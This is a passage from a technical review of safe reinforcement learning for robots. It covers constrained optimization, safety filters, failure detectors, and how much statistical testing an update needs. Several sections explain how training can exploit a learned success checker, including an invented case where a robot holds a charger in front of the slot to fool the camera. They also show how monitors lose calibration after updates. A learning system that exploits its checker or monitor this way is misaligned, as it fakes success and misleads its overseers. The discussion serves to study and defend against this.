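On the four-legged robot and the arm, EWC reduced forgetting, but the safety cost rose. These increases could be chance, because each figure averages only five training runs and the results varied widely, especially for the arm. The evidence is stronger that EWC alone left the safety cost far higher than the penalty did on the two running robots. EWC preserves whatever the policy has learned, and these policies had learned to run as fast as possible.

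Constrained policy optimization, a method that does limit unsafe behavior, let the arm complete 85% of its tasks. But the arm tipped the mug much more often just after the task changed from the faucet to the button, and again when the button task returned, although the rule about the mug had never changed. Coursey and colleagues conclude that the policy had forgotten the rule.

The paper's own method subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward and adds elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It avoided these spikes, but the arm completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 89% when trained on the task reward alone. The method may have avoided the spikes partly because an arm that barely moves past the mug has few chances to tip it.

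Where the penalty is applied also matters. When Coursey and colleagues added it to the training loss instead of the reward, the runner's safety cost was 6,423, exactly as with EWC alone. They suggest that the penalty was too weak there, but since the figures are identical, it probably had no effect at all. They also tried making parameters linked to unsafe behaviour easier to overwrite. A policy can forget an unsafe movement without learning a safe one, and this change did not make the robots reliably safer.

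### Safe Continual Domain Adaptation

Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had more success, and on a real robot. Their method also combines EWC with a separate measure of safety, but it starts from a policy that has already learned to limit its safety cost:

1. **Train broadly.** The policy practises in a simulator that varies the joints' behaviour and adds sensor noise. One value function predicts reward and another predicts safety cost.
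2. **Balance the goals.** If the safety cost is above its limit, training only reduces that cost. If it is well below, training only raises reward. Near the limit, training pursues both, and where they conflict it removes the part of each change that would work against the other.
3. **Protect the general policy.** A program measures which parameters matter most across the simulated conditions, for use by EWC.
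4. **Adapt on the robot.** Training continues on the real arm, with EWC and a safety limit set at 10% of the original.

The team tested the method on a KUKA industrial arm that used two joints to reach a target and hold still. An attempt stopped if a joint reached its safety limit. The policy adapted to four targets in turn, with 100 attempts at each.

Even with EWC, policies that adapted for reward alone moved faster, overshot the targets, hit the joint limits and did not recover. This is stronger evidence than the comparison in Coursey and colleagues' table, because these policies had learned to respect a safety limit before they began to adapt. Training for safety without EWC reduced the violations but overfitted the policy to the current target. Only combining safety training with EWC improved the total of reward and safety over all four targets, compared with the policy that had never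 adapted.

The combination also adapted more slowly. To stay safe near a joint limit, the arm sometimes slowed down or stayed away from the target, which reduced its reward.

In a second test, the arm had to grasp a 5 cm box on a stand without colliding with anything. After 100 attempts with the box in one position, its success rate rose from 20% to 60% and the safety cost fell to zero. These figures come from only five training runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

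The method relies on changes on the real robot staying within the range that the simulator covered, and it cannot detect when they fall outside it. It also limits only the average safety cost, so a single serious collision is still possible. The two studies are compatible. A policy's safety needs protection as well as its skills, and protecting both seems much easier when the task stays the same and the robot changes only a little. Nguyen and colleagues found that existing systems do not explicitly prevent updates from reducing safety-critical abilities.

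### Learning from wrong judgments

Having people judge whether a robot succeeded is expensive, so researchers increasingly use vision-language models. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

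The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, but no model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on fine contact. Newer models may do better. All five models trained specifically to detect failures scored below the general models they came from. The models tended to count unclear cases as successes. In one case, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the model reported that the apple was in the bowl.

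Some published scores are much higher than 0.77, such as the 0.965 that a model achieved on 279 attempts in *TOPReward* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, because 0.965 is the probability that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure. The 279 attempts also came from a single source, and a detector can perform worse on data from other sources. Navasardyan and colleagues show that Guardian, a specialized detector, scored 0.85 and 0.74 on data from its own developers but averaged only 0.60 on the other sources.

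The harm from these errors depends on how training uses the judgments. Suppose a detector correctly identifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures, and a policy succeeds in half of its rollouts. Out of 100 rollouts, the detector accepts about 38 successes and 12 failures. A policy trained to imitate the accepted rollouts would copy some mistakes, but that data would still have a smaller share of failures than the full set.

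Using the detector as a reward is riskier, because training can exploit its errors just as it exploits a world model's. In an invented example, a robot inserts a charger correctly 70% of the time, and the detector accepts 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures, so the average reward is 0.69. If the robot instead holds the charger in front of the slot, the charger looks inserted from the camera's angle, and the detector accepts 90% of these attempts, which raises the average reward to 0.90. Training would then favor holding the charger there, and real success would fall to zero. A similar illusion appears in one FailBench recording, where grapes seemed to be in the gripper from one camera and the model judged the attempt a success, even though two other cameras showed the grapes on the table.

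*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of checking robots' behaviour. It gives no overall error rate, but it explains why an average error rate is not enough to judge a checker used as a reward. When a checker is used to select from recordings made without it, its errors tend to average out. When a policy is trained to score highly with the checker, one type of movement that the checker wrongly accepts can ruin the policy. The clearest measurements of how training exploits such errors come from language models. For robots, Wan and colleagues found no shared test of how easily training can exploit a learned checker.

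One proposed test scores the first and last policies twice, once with the checker used in training and once with independent checkers. If the training checker's score rises by 30 points and the others' by 10, only a third of the gain appears on the independent checkers. The same problem arises when a robot updates its own checker. Zhou and colleagues warn that a checker that approves its own changes could learn to meet its own standard without getting better, so they require a separate evaluator that the robot cannot change or train on.

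Rewarding only a measurable final result also gives the robot fewer ways to earn reward without doing the task. A packing robot could receive a reward of 1 if a sensor detects that the lid is shut and 0 otherwise, with no learned score for looking close to success. Wan and colleagues cite SimpleVLA-RL, which used only a simulator's success check as its reward and reached nearly perfect success from one demonstration per task.

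A simple check of success can still be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) describes simulated tests that end as soon as the check is satisfied, so a robot can get credit for merely passing through the right position. Requiring the object to stay in place for a few seconds after release would prevent this. A check of the final state also misses excessive force and collisions along the way. In the benchmarks from Wan and colleagues' survey that measure safety separately, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

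### Learning too much from one robot

Suppose one robot's camera points slightly to the right, and its policy learns to compensate by aiming slightly to the left. That robot then succeeds more often. If other robots receive the same update, they may all miss, and the first robot will miss too once someone straightens its camera.

Josifovski and colleagues saw this kind of overfitting when their policy adapted to one target without EWC. It may also have occurred in the eight-robot runs where Collective Experience Learning made policies worse.

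Keeping recordings from other robots in the training data should reduce the risk of overfitting. Putting corrections for one robot's hardware in a module that other robots don't receive should also help. Engineers need to test a shared update on robots that supplied none of the new data to find out whether it has overfitted.

### Safeguards that no longer fit the policy

Many robots have a monitor that raises an alarm when a rollout seems to be going wrong. Some monitors use the policy's internal features, the numbers it computes between the camera images and the movement. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a measure of how far the features in the policy's last layer are from their usual values with a check on whether successive sequences of movements agree with each other.

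Engineers calibrate this kind of monitor on rollouts with known outcomes. If the alarm score stays below 8 in 95% of successful rollouts, they can set the alarm at 8 and expect false alarms in about 5% of successful rollouts. This assumes later rollouts are similar to those used for calibration.

An update can break this condition because the robot may move differently and get into new situations, or because its changed parameters may produce different internal features in the same situation. Successful rollouts might then score 10 and set off constant alarms or, more dangerously, failures might score 6 and go undetected. Wan and colleagues note that the statistical guarantee holds for a frozen policy and weakens once a policy trains against the monitor.

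The remedy is to recalibrate the monitor on rollouts from the updated policy. Some methods recalibrate continuously, but they guarantee the intended error rate only in the long run. False alarms are fairly easy to check because a good policy produces plenty of successes, but missed failures are harder to check because failures are rare. If a policy fails in 1.7% of rollouts, engineers need about 1,200 rollouts to see 20 failures.

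A safeguard that does not use the policy's features avoids part of the problem. For example, a force sensor measures the same thing before and after an update. But a safeguard's limits may still depend on how the old policy moved. If an update makes an arm move 20% faster, the arm needs 44% more distance to stop with the same braking, so a safety distance based on the old speed may be too short.

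## How can a robot try new actions without causing harm?

A robot that learns by trial and error will sometimes choose a movement that nobody has tested. Engineers can reduce the risk at three points. During training, they can penalize movements that lead to safety violations. Before a trial, they can rule out settings whose results are too uncertain. While the robot moves, a runtime filter between the policy and the motors can change or block unsafe commands.

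### Limits on average safety cost

To penalize violations during training, engineers give each rollout a safety cost as well as a reward. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J is the expected reward of a rollout, J_C is its expected safety cost and d is the limit.

A common way to solve this is to put a price on violations. The price, known as a Lagrange multiplier and written λ, combines the two scores into one:

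J(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d).

Suppose a short cut past a shelf raises the expected reward by 0.5 but adds one expected violation. The short cut is worth taking if λ, the penalty per violation, is 0.3, but not if it is 0.6. Training adjusts λ automatically, raising it while violations are above the limit and lowering it, but never below zero, while they are under the limit. With a limit of 2 violations, a measured count of 5 and an adjustment rate of 0.1, λ rises by 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 0.3.

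If training converges, the final policy's average cost should be close to or below the limit. Until then, the policy can exceed the limit because λ takes time to rise. Each violation is harmless in a simulator but is a real collision on hardware.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit as well. Before each update, their method uses rollouts by the current policy to estimate how a small change would affect reward and cost. It then makes the change with the largest estimated gain in reward, provided that

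J_C(current policy) + estimated change in cost ≤ d

and that the new policy differs from the current one by no more than a set amount, δ. The second condition matters because the estimates are reliable only for similar policies.

The estimates can still be wrong, so the new policy may exceed the limit. In the worst case,

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)².

Here γ again makes later steps count for less, and ε is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choice of movement causes in any one situation. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 × ε. If a step can cost at most 1, the total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.07. The method worked well on simulated walking robots, but the mathematics alone guarantees little for a real one.

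### SafeVLA

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a Lagrange multiplier to train VLAs. A simulated robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both in homes with tight corners, crowded fragile objects, knives balanced on table edges and lit stoves. The researchers counted one violation for each step that broke a safety rule and one for each longer sequence that ended in an accident. They set the limit at 20% of the count reached by FLaRe, a method that trains for task reward alone.

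The table gives the success rate and the average safety cost per rollout.

| Task | Task reward only (FLaRe) | FLaRe with a penalty in the reward | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an object | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
| Picking up an object | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
| Finding and picking up | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

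SafeVLA's total cost across the three tasks was 84% lower than FLaRe's, and its average success rate was about three percentage points higher. Among policies that stayed within the same cost limit, SafeVLA's policy, trained with an adjustable penalty, succeeded more often than any trained with a fixed one.

When the team trained the policy in simple one-room scenes without the dangerous scenes, its cost at finding objects was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and its success rate fell to 64.5%. A robot apparently has to encounter hazards to learn to avoid them, which is a good reason to do this part of the training in simulation.

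Zhang and colleagues also gave the policies tasks they could not complete. FLaRe's policy kept colliding with things, and its average cost was 71.7. SafeVLA's policy usually searched for a while and then mostly stopped moving, and its average cost was 2.2. SafeVLA's behavior is useful because a robot at work will sometimes receive an instruction it can't carry out.

Still, eight violations per attempt to find and pick up an object is far too many for a real home, and the number rose to 15 when the researchers changed the colors in the scenes. Training took 15 to 25 million simulated steps per task. The only evidence from real hardware is a demonstration of one picking task.

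*SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video world model to predict future safety costs during training, so the policy can learn from imagined accidents. As with imagined rewards, though, the policy may learn movements that look safe only because the model's predictions are wrong.

### What an average can hide

Two hypothetical robot arms are each allowed an average of one violation per rollout, with each step of unsafe contact counting as one violation. The first brushes against a shelf for one step in every rollout. The second has no violations in 99 rollouts, then pins someone's hand against the shelf for 100 steps in the next. Both average one violation per rollout, so both meet the limit.

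Zhang and colleagues looked for such rare, severe cases. They report that SafeVLA eliminated rollouts with a cost above 10 and that its worst rollout had about one thirty-fifth the cost of FLaRe's worst. This is encouraging, but it is hard to reconcile with an average cost of 8.1 on the hardest task unless nearly every rollout there had several violations. Counting steps also misses differences in severity, because a step of light contact with a door counts the same as a step of contact with a hot stove.

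A graded cost can reflect severity better. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a set of safety tests for VLAs, measures how much room is left before a violation, such as the allowed contact force minus the measured force. If the limit is 50 newtons and the warning zone starts at 40, a contact of 45 newtons adds some cost and one of 49 adds more. Engineers could use the same measure in training. Zhou and colleagues also describe methods that give extra weight to severe outcomes instead of limiting only the average.

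A robot can also have a low cost because it hardly moves. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested policies from 20 training runs on a simulated course called FormulaOne. None of the 1,000 test rollouts completed any of the course's seven stages. Across six training methods, average cost rose with distance traveled (correlation 0.98). The paper therefore does not treat the lower costs as evidence of safety. SafeVLA's results are more convincing because its success rates did not fall.

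### Testing only settings that look safe

A limit on average harm allows the robot to try a dangerous movement and learn from the result. A stricter approach allows the movement only if earlier trials suggest it will be safe.

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) did this with a small four-rotor drone. They tuned two numbers in its controller that set how strongly it reacted to its position error and to its speed. In each trial, the drone had to move one meter sideways, and a program scored its flight over five seconds. Some of the 10,000 possible combinations of the two numbers would certainly have crashed the drone.

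The program used a Gaussian process, the kind of statistical model that helped Cully and colleagues' damaged robot choose gaits. From the trials so far, the model predicts a score μ for each untested combination and an uncertainty σ, which grows with distance from the tested ones. The drone may try a combination only if

μ − 2σ ≥ J_min,

where J_min is the lowest acceptable score, set slightly below that of the starting controller.

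Suppose J_min is 0. A combination with a predicted score of 0.30 and an uncertainty of 0.10 passes, because 0.30 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.10. One with a predicted score of 0.40 and an uncertainty of 0.25 fails, because 0.40 − 2 × 0.25 = −0.10, even though it would probably fly better. The program may approve it later, once trials of similar combinations have reduced the uncertainty.

From the approved combinations, the program picks out those that might be the best and those that might reveal more safe combinations. It then tries the one whose result is most uncertain. In 30 trials, the drone never scored below the threshold, and it ended with a fast, smooth response. A standard search without the safety rule would have begun with an unstable controller.

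The guarantee is probabilistic. If the model is right, a combination that only just passes has about a 2.3% chance of scoring below the threshold. Zhou and colleagues give the general rule that the chance of at least one violation is at most the sum of the chances in each round. Most trials are much safer than the borderline ones, but a robot that never stops learning runs so many trials that even small risks add up. With a limit of 0.1% per trial, the sum can reach 100% after 1,000 trials, and the rule then no longer guarantees anything.

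The method also needs a safe starting controller and a correct assumption about how quickly performance can change. Berkenkamp and colleagues assumed that a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in either number could make the drone fly very differently. If performance drops more sharply than assumed, the program may approve a combination that makes the drone crash. Their score measured flight quality and only indirectly reflected danger, but a follow-up, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), allows separate limits on other quantities.

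This method works when there are only a few settings to adjust, such as an arm's top speed and grip force. Two settings with 100 values each give 10,000 combinations, but ten give 10²⁰. A vision-language-action model (VLA) has too many parameters to check this way.

### Making sure there is a way back

The drone could begin each trial from a controller known to be safe. A robot exploring a warehouse starts each movement where the last one ended, so it also has to avoid places it can't leave, such as the bottom of a ramp that is safe to roll down but too steep to climb.

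Zhou and colleagues describe exploration methods that let a robot visit a new place only if it can get there through places that its model predicts are safe and can then return to a place already known to be safe. Before going down the ramp, the robot would have to predict that it can climb back up.

A robot may lose a safe way back as it or its surroundings change. For example, worn wheels might make a familiar ramp too steep to climb. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue that the robot may have to explore a smaller region as such changes occur, and that it must pause physical exploration if every remaining trial would leave it without a safe way to continue.

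### Runtime filters

A runtime filter checks every command as the robot moves, including commands from a policy that has just started learning. One common type uses a control barrier function, which measures how far the robot is from breaking a limit.

Take a robot driving towards a person who is standing still. Let d now be the distance between them, and let d_min be the smallest distance allowed. The barrier function is

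h = d − d_min,

and the robot is within its limit as long as h is not negative. The filter lets h shrink only at a rate proportional to its size:

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

If the robot approaches at speed v, then d shrinks at speed v, so dh/dt = −v. Putting this into the rule gives

v ≤ α(d − d_min).

With α = 2 per second and d_min = 0.2 m, the robot may move at 1.0 m/s when it is 0.7 m away, at 0.2 m/s when it is 0.3 m away, and not at all at 0.2 m. If it always moves at the highest speed allowed, the margin shrinks as h(t) = h(0) × e^(−αt). A margin of 50 cm becomes 18 cm after half a second and 7 cm after one second, but it never reaches zero.

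The filter changes the policy's command as little as possible. If the policy commands 0.8 m/s at a distance of 0.7 m, the filter leaves the command unchanged. At 0.5 m, the filter reduces it to 0.6 m/s, the highest speed allowed at that distance. For robots with several motors, *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) showed how to combine such safety rules with the robot's goals in a calculation that runs in real time.

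This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on average cost. If its assumptions hold, a robot that starts within the safety limit stays within it on every rollout, whatever the policy does. *VLSA* (2025) argues for adding such a layer to VLAs because penalties during training leave safety dependent on what the model outputs.

However, the assumptions are demanding. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the distance shrinks at v + 1.6, and the rule at 0.7 m becomes v ≤ 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the robot has to back away at 0.6 m/s or faster. If there is a wall behind it, no command satisfies the rule. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that show in advance where such conflicts can occur, but only for robots whose motion follows linear equations.

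The simple rule also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. At 1.0 m/s, the rule requires the robot to slow down by 2 m/s every second. If the brakes can slow it by only 0.8 m/s every second, the robot takes 62.5 cm to stop and ends up 7.5 cm from the person instead of 20 cm. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) covers versions of the method that account for limited motors and for robots whose commands set acceleration instead of speed.

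Errors in the measured distance cause similar trouble. If the robot is 0.25 m from the person but its camera system estimates 0.35 m, the filter allows 0.3 m/s instead of 0.1 m/s. Engineers can add a margin for errors of a known size, as one team did for a Segway that steered by camera. A wrong description of the robot's own body causes the same problem, because the filter can't protect a gripper that is longer than the length recorded in its software. Nguyen and colleagues found that current safeguards largely don't cover updates to that description.

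A filter can also prevent the robot from finishing its work. If a person stands between the robot and a shelf, the policy may keep commanding it forward while the filter keeps stopping it. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyzes such standstills and cases where the robot repeats the same loop.

A learning robot has to record both the command its policy proposed and the one it carried out. Otherwise, it may credit a proposed speed of 0.8 m/s for a success it achieved at 0.6 m/s. Zhou and colleagues warn that frequent corrections by the safety filter can hide an unsafe policy, and that removing the filter after training also removes its protection.

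### Checking that the robot can still stop

A robot can be within its safety limits and already be unable to stay within them. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.2 m from people, and it is moving at 1 m/s towards a person 0.6 m away. If it can slow down by at most 1 m/s every second, it needs 0.5 m to stop. Even if it brakes at once, it will end up 0.1 m from the person and break the limit.

Reachability analysis calculates the best outcome that is still possible:

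V(s) = the highest value, over all possible policies, of the smallest future margin.

In this example V is −0.1 m. From 0.8 m away V would be +0.1 m, so the robot could still stop in time. A filter based on V can let the policy act freely while V is well above zero and take over as V gets close to zero. The calculation can also allow for disturbances, such as a slippery floor, if engineers have included them in the model.

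The exact calculation is practical only for simple robots. A table with 100 values each for distance and speed has 10,000 entries. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so a table with 100 values for each would need 10²⁸ entries.

Predictive filters don't need the table because they plan as the robot moves. Before allowing a command, the filter predicts its result and looks for a series of follow-up commands that would bring the robot to a safe state, such as standing still in a clear space. If it finds one, the robot carries out the command and stores the series as its emergency plan. If it doesn't, the robot follows the plan stored one step earlier. The robot therefore always has a plan if it started with one and the predictions are accurate enough.

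A simpler arrangement uses a separate backup controller, which takes over when a switching rule detects danger. The switch has to happen while the backup can still prevent harm. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels 20 cm closer to an obstacle during a 0.2-second delay. The right backup depends on the robot. For an arm on a table, stopping is usually enough, but a humanoid that freezes in mid-step will fall.

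Engineers can write the backup controller by hand or train it. Zhou and colleagues describe Recovery RL, which learns recovery movements from estimates of future violations. They point out that all such methods need a state from which recovery is possible, and that going back to an earlier policy can't fix a broken part or a floor that has become slippery.

### Estimating danger from camera images

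The filters described so far need measurements such as the distance to a person, while a VLA works from images. Several groups therefore train models to estimate danger directly from images.

A robot's policy may already contain the information needed to avoid harm. According to *SALSA*, trained vision-language-action models (VLAs) internally distinguish people from objects and represent signs of a coming collision, but policies trained by imitation don't act on these signals appropriately.

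*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) trains a model to estimate the reachability value V from images. For each image, a vision-language model first judges how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading for it or touching it, whether something hides it, and how much room there is to maneuver. A weighted sum of these judgments, adjusted to match a yes-or-no safety label for each rollout, gives the current safety margin. The model that estimates V then learns how small that margin could become.

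Where the estimate indicates that the robot can remain safe, training optimizes the policy only for the task reward. Near danger, training instead makes safer movements more likely, regardless of the reward. This method does not encourage caution where there is no danger, whereas a penalty on average cost can make the policy cautious everywhere.

Across five navigation and arm tasks, ShieldVLA reduced the safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. But violations still occurred, and ShieldVLA doesn't run a filter after deployment. Tayal and Nambi report safety only as measured results because the learned estimate can be wrong.

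Other groups run a filter that continuously checks the robot's proposed movements. In a latent safety filter, a world model compresses the camera images into a short list of numbers. A learned function uses these numbers to compute a score that estimates whether the robot could still avoid a violation after the proposed movement. If the score is too low, the filter substitutes a safer movement. Such a filter can cover hazards that are hard to write down, such as a cup about to spill, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the learned model. The filter may fail in unfamiliar situations, which the robot encounters when it explores.

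### Failure detectors

A failure detector warns that a rollout is going wrong, so the robot can stop or ask for help. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to read a VLA's internal features and output a failure score as the robot works. The features of failing rollouts are similar across tasks, so the detector also works on tasks it wasn't trained on. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

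The researchers calibrated the alarm on successful rollouts. Because the score changes during a rollout, they set a separate threshold for each moment, so that at most a chosen share of successful rollouts should cause a false alarm.

This limits false alarms but does not ensure that the detector catches failures, since a detector that never raised an alarm would also meet the limit. The evidence that SAFE catches failures comes from tests. On new tasks, averaged over four simulated test sets, one version gave a random failed rollout a higher score than a random successful one 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative. It also did best on 780 recorded rollouts from a real robot arm performing 13 tasks.

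Even the limit on false alarms does not strictly cover the tests on new tasks, because the researchers set the thresholds using familiar ones. *SAFECAST* (2026) adapts the approach to changed conditions but keeps the policy frozen, so a robot that learns would still need the recalibration described earlier.

Engineers can also limit missed failures. Zhou and colleagues cite a detector for camera-guided robots with bounds on both kinds of error, but the bounds apply only to the outcomes it was designed to predict.

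A failure detector may also warn too late or miss dangerous behavior. In one of SAFE's real-world tests, the alarm sounded after an object had slipped out of the gripper. The detector learns from task success and failure, so it isn't trained to flag a robot that completes its task but presses dangerously hard. Failure detectors are useful for deciding when to call a person, but they can't replace a physical limit on speed or force.

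### KinetIQ Ascend: trial and error on real hardware

KinetIQ Ascend, which Humanoid announced in June 2026, trains two-armed robots by reinforcement learning on real hardware around the clock. The robots handle heavy objects, so collisions and large forces are routine, and exploration adds more of both.

The first precaution is to keep exploration close to what the robot already does. The policy produces a movement by refining random noise in stages, and during training the company adds extra noise at one of these stages. It sets the extra noise as high as it can without noticeably worsening the policy. It adds none at the last stage, because that would make the arm jitter.

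The joints also yield when the arm hits something, which reduces the force of the contact. Once a joint reaches the end of its range, however, the force goes straight into the robot's structure. A stiffer arm keeps its joints within their range but absorbs less of the impact.

Humanoid therefore added a second safeguard, which measures force and twist at the wrist. When they exceed a threshold, the robot stops and replays its recent commands in reverse, pulling the arm back along the path it just followed without trouble. The arm could still hit someone who has since stepped into that path. The wrist sensor also can't measure a collision at the elbow, so the robot has to rely on its yielding joints there.

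A safety stop also ends the rollout, so the robot loses the reward for completing the task. Humanoid reports that the stops became less frequent as training went on. The policy had learned to avoid excessive force.

This signal does not firmly limit the number of stops, though, because the policy can trade safety for speed. In an invented example, completing a task is worth 1, and the reward shrinks by 1% for each second it takes. A fast grasp takes 8 seconds and causes a safety stop 4% of the time. A careful grasp takes 12 seconds and causes a stop 1% of the time. If every attempt without a stop succeeds, the fast grasp earns 0.96 × 0.99⁸ = 0.886 on average and the careful one earns 0.99 × 0.99¹² = 0.878. Training would favor the fast grasp, even though it causes four times as many safety stops. A separate limit on safety stops could prevent this.

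Training also caused a problem that the force sensor would detect only if the robot hit something. After long runs, the arm not doing the task slowly drifted out of position. This happened because of how the policy joins its movements. It predicts two seconds of movement at a time, but the robot carries out only the first fifth of a second before switching to a new prediction. To make the switch smooth, the policy receives the movements that the robot will make while it computes the next prediction, and it has to copy them before continuing.

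Reinforcement learning rewarded only the movements that the robot carried out, never the copying, so the copies became less accurate. Each inaccurate prediction then supplied the input for the next one, and the errors grew. Eventually the robot began to oscillate and training broke down. Humanoid fixed this by adding a term to the training loss:

loss = policy loss + λ_V × value loss + λ_pref × copying error.

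The last term penalizes inaccurate copying whether or not the movement earned a reward. With this term, the idle arm stayed in place and training remained stable.

The company also raised the robots' speed gradually. On one task, the robot first carried out 60 commands per second, then 75, then 90. Performance fell after each increase, and training restored it before the next. Moving straight to the highest speed made the starting policy perform so poorly that training could not reliably recover. Gradual increases also limit bad movements at high speed, which matters because an arm moving 1.5 times as fast carries 2.25 times as much energy into a collision.

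Humanoid tested the method on three tasks and compared each new policy with a frozen reference policy running over the same period.

| Task | Training time | Success before and after | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving steel rings from a bin to a conveyor | 5 days | 60% to 67% of grasps | 291 to 412 rings an hour (+42%) |
| Handing a bottle to a person | 3 days | 80% to 98% of rollouts | +85% |
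| Lifting a container with both arms | 4 days | 77.6% to 98.9% of rollouts | 122 to 279 containers an hour (+129%) |

On the first task, the robot practised only the grasp but afterwards did the whole job at the higher speed. Practice with bottles also raised throughput by 40% with snack cans and 13% with soft bags, neither of which the robot had handled during this training. A robot that can practise one stage with one object needs fewer risky trials, which makes training safer and less expensive.

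These are the company's own figures, and The Robot Report's *Humanoid says KinetIQ Ascend reinforcement learning approaches human-level dexterity* (2026) repeats them without an independent test. The figures measure completed tasks, so they don't show how often the robots exceeded a force limit. At 279 containers an hour, a success rate of 98.9% means about three failures an hour. Humanoid's target of 99.9% would reduce that to about one every three and a half hours.

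## How much testing does an update need before robots use it?

Humanoid's container-lifting policy succeeded in 98.9% of rollouts, and the company wants 99.9%. Suppose another week of training produces a policy that may have reached that target. The new policy is a candidate update until someone approves it for use on robots. Its acceptance test is the evidence required for that approval.

### What a number of trials can prove

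If a policy fails in a share p of its rollouts, the chance that it completes n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A policy with a 1% failure rate completes 100 in a row 37% of the time, so 100 rollouts without a failure are weak evidence of a failure rate below 1%. Its chance of completing 299 in a row is just under 5%, so an engineer who sees that many without a failure can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such rollouts. As a rule of thumb, n rollouts without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most 3/n, with the same confidence.

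A single failure makes the test longer. To show a failure rate below 1%, the engineer needs 473 rollouts if one fails and 628 if two fail. The engineer has to choose the number of rollouts before starting, for reasons explained below.

Requiring 299 rollouts without a failure also rejects many good policies. A policy with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the allowed rate, passes only 22% of the time. Even one with a failure rate of 0.1% passes only 74% of the time.

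How long this testing takes depends on the task. At 279 containers an hour, 3,000 rollouts take about 11 hours. Packing a phone takes two to three minutes, so the same test would take one robot about 125 hours, not counting resets.

Most published robot results rest on far fewer trials. The best phone-packing policy trained with Collective Experience Learning succeeded in 118 of 120 test rollouts. That result is consistent with a true failure rate of about 0.5% to 5.9%, so it doesn't show that the robot fails less than once in 50 attempts.

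Comparing two good policies takes more trials still. For a test that wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time and detects a real one 80% of the time, the number of rollouts for each policy is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Telling 80% from 95% takes about 72 rollouts per policy. Telling 95% from 97% takes about 1,500, because halving the gap between two policies roughly quadruples the number of trials. As a robot gets better, its updates tend to bring smaller gains, and each gain becomes harder to confirm.

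These figures hold only if the test rollouts are independent and resemble the robot's future work. Three thousand rollouts at one table, with one charger and the same lighting, are weak evidence of how the robot will perform at a different table. Fewer rollouts spread across several robots and workstations can be more informative.

### Stopping a test early

An engineer who planned 50 rollouts might want to stop after 20 because the new policy looks clearly better, or to add 30 because the result is close. With an ordinary statistical test, both are mistakes, because each extra look at the results is another chance for a "significant" difference to appear by luck. If two policies are equally good and the engineer checks five times at evenly spaced points, the chance of a false result rises from 5% to about 14%.

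Sequential tests account for these repeated looks at the results. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) describe one called STEP in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* The engineer sets a maximum number of trials and a total risk of error, for example 500 trials and 5%. STEP spreads the risk evenly, so each trial is allotted 0.01%. Before testing starts, a program works out which combinations of successes and failures would justify a decision after each trial without exceeding the risk allowed so far.

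On a towel-folding task, one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 rollouts and a later version of it in 92%. STEP would have reached the right decision after 19 rollouts with each policy, or after 23 if the engineer had allowed for up to 500. On another task, two policies succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 rollouts each, and neither STEP nor two competing sequential tests reached a decision. Many engineers would probably have released the second policy on those results, although a real gap of that size takes about 490 rollouts per policy to detect reliably, by the formula above.

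Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to tests with partial credit. Their method, N-SCORE, keeps a running evidence score X, which starts at 1. After each pair of rollouts, one with each policy, it updates the score:

X_new = X_old × [1 + ξ × (r_new policy − r_old policy)].

Here r is the result of a rollout and ξ sets how strongly one result moves the score X. Both range from 0 to 1. With ξ = 0.5, the score grows by half when only the new policy succeeds, halves when only the old one does, and stays the same if both succeed or both fail. The test stops in favor of the new policy when X reaches 1 divided by the allowed risk, which is 20 for a risk of 5%. Eight pairs in a row in which only the new policy succeeds would be enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 26.

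The score behaves like a bettor's money. If the new policy is no better, the score does not grow on average, and a gambler who starts with $1 in a game with no advantage has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding $20. That limit holds however often the engineer checks the results. N-SCORE also adjusts ξ as results come in, using only earlier rollouts.

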